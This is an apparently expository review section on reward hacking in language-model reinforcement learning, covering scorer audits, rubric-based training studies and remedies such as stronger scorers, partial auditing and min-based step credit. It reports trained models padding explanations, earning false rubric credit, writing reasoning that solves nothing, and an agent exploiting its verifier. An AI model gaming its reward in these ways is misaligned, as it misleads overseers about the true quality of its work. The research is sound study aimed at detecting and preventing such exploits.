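Before training, they audited each scorer on texts with known citations. They measured its selection error, counting a tie as half an error, and its average gap from the true score, which is positive for an optimistic scorer and negative for a pessimistic one. Training then ran for 150 steps, with eight explanations of the same decision at each step. The model started at a true quality of 0.731 on 96 test cases from policies outside the training set. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

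| Scorer used in training | Selection error | Average gap | True quality afterwards | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
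| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

With the sufficiency scorer, the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. By the end, the scorer's average rating on the test cases was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The scorer gave the explanation with eight features a perfect score, because citing nearly every feature is bound to determine the decision. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only scorer led to the same behaviour.

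The outcome-only scorer failed because nearly every explanation named the right decision. All eight explanations in a group usually got the same score, so their advantages were zero, and the model had no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

The judge did no measurable harm. It ranked the audit texts fairly well, and the model trained with it finished close to the average of 0.871 for the exact reward. The judge had looked risky at first because it gave the untrained model's explanations an average of 0.884, well above their true quality of 0.731. This was a single run with one judge, which only had to identify which features a text cited, a much easier task than judging whether an agent took a sensible step.

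Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic errors do more damage than pessimistic ones. An optimistic scorer can reward a bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward for good behaviour. The first set of runs supports this only indirectly. The sufficiency scorer and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and led to similar true quality, but the sufficiency runs updated the model in only 55–66% of steps, while the noisy runs did so in every step. Damage was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of steps with an update. For the same value of that product, optimistic scorers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

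Repeat runs with different software give more direct support. In the most closely matched setting, the sufficiency scorer lowered true quality by 0.083 and 0.093 relative to the exact reward, while the 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The coarse and outdated scorers were again harmless there. The repeats also covered a second model and several technical variations. The sufficiency scorer lowered true quality in all ten of them, by more than two standard errors in seven.

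The size of the damage did not replicate. Training against the sufficiency scorer reduced quality by 0.218 on average in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats. The researchers tested several technical explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the difference. This kind of audit can therefore help identify dangerous scorers, but it can't yet predict how much quality a training run will lose.

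The model also padded its explanations of real access policies it had not seen. These padded explanations got the highest overall quality score of any version tested, 0.779, because so many features were relevant that citing almost all of them raised the score. The test cases rewarded padding, so an otherwise sound measure hid the fault the model had learned.

### Training against a rubric

Open-ended answers have no exact reward, so developers often use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong scorer. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. On the untrained model's answers, the weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini,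 agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the scorer had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training scorer | Newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected | Newly credited scientific criteria that the panel rejected |
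|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak scorer did not change during training, but its errors became more frequent because the policy increasingly produced answers that the scorer misjudged. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong scorer was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credits with the weak scorer.

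Both scorers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never stated, or treated a related topic as the required point. A scorer that checks an agent's subgoals could make the same mistakes, for example by counting a hotel search as a confirmed booking.

A strong scorer did not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or other undesirable content. These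 results come from one training run per setting, and the judges may miss some of the same problems as the scorers.

Scorers for agents can have the same imbalance, for example when judges reward needless tool calls. During training on Gaia2, a set of tasks for digital assistants in a simulated environment, the agent learned to exploit the verifier that supplied its reward.

### Evidence for the remedies

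Using a stronger scorer is the remedy with the broadest support. It greatly reduced false credits in the rubric study, and larger proxy reward models led to higher true reward in the experiments with a gold model. A stronger scorer can't correct an objective that leaves out something important, so the developer also has to check the objective itself.

An audit before training uses few resources compared with a failed run, and in the access-policy experiment, selection error was more informative than the average size of the scoring error. But the audit found the sufficiency scorer's weakness because its texts included padded explanations, and it could have missed exploits that nobody thought to include. An equivalent audit for agents would need pairs of trajectories where we know which one is better, including attempts that look productive but achieve little.

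Audits during training can catch behaviour that the developers did not foresee. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a scorer's own feedback can't reveal which of the answers it accepts are wrong. The rewards and the policy's updates would be identical if all those answers were right, so a more detailed log of the same run doesn't help, and identifying the wrong answers requires some outside information about correctness.

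Moya and colleagues' method has an auditor check some of the accepted answers, then adds a correction that makes the errors it finds less likely. The method removes the part of the correction that would slow the growth in accepted answers, so probability moves from wrong accepted answers to right ones. They tested it on a digit-replacement task in which the scorer checked only the last two digits and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending. After ordinary training, the scorer accepted 99.4% of a small model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits covered a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, and with full auditing, 97.2% were.

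The gain is large, but the task was designed to encourage exploitation, and the audits were always correct. Auditing a long agent trajectory would take far more work than checking a row of digits. The result is still encouraging because partial auditing worked almost as well as complete auditing.

Another remedy changes how training combines step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on human correctness labels for mathematics and used it to train three policies. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own and all later rewards. If four steps score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, the first step gets +0.7 even though the solution contains a serious error. The policy can raise that total by adding easy steps. In practice, it learned to write introductory reasoning without solving the problem.

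Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest reward from the current step onwards. All four steps in the example then get −0.8, and any step after the worst one gets 0. Training with summed credit collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. This is strong evidence against summing correctness scores in mathematics, but it doesn't apply to progress scores, which are meant to be summed. The minimum may also be too harsh for agents that can repair their mistakes, as it is when choosing among plans.

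Cheng and colleagues also combined step scores with rewards from checked final answers, which made up 10% of the supervision. This produced their best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% over five tests. Final rewards limit how much a policy can gain from convincing steps that don't lead to a correct answer, while step scores guide training when all attempts have the same outcome. The outcome check must also be reliable. In some runs, it accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

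The evidence for ensembles, which combine several scorers and give weight to the more cautious ones, is mixed. They reduced over-optimisation in experiments with a gold model, both with clean labels and 25% label noise. They help when the scorers make different mistakes, but in Choudhury's AgentPRM experiment none of the scorers detected the agent's decline.

Developers can also limit how far they optimise. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original policy worked no better than stopping earlier, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. To decide when to stop, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the policy's ordinary answers resembled the answers it wrote when shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak scorer, the training reward kept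 rising until about the end, so it did not show when to stop. Moya and colleagues proved that no measure based only on the training record can be reliable in every case, so developers would still need to check true quality occasionally.
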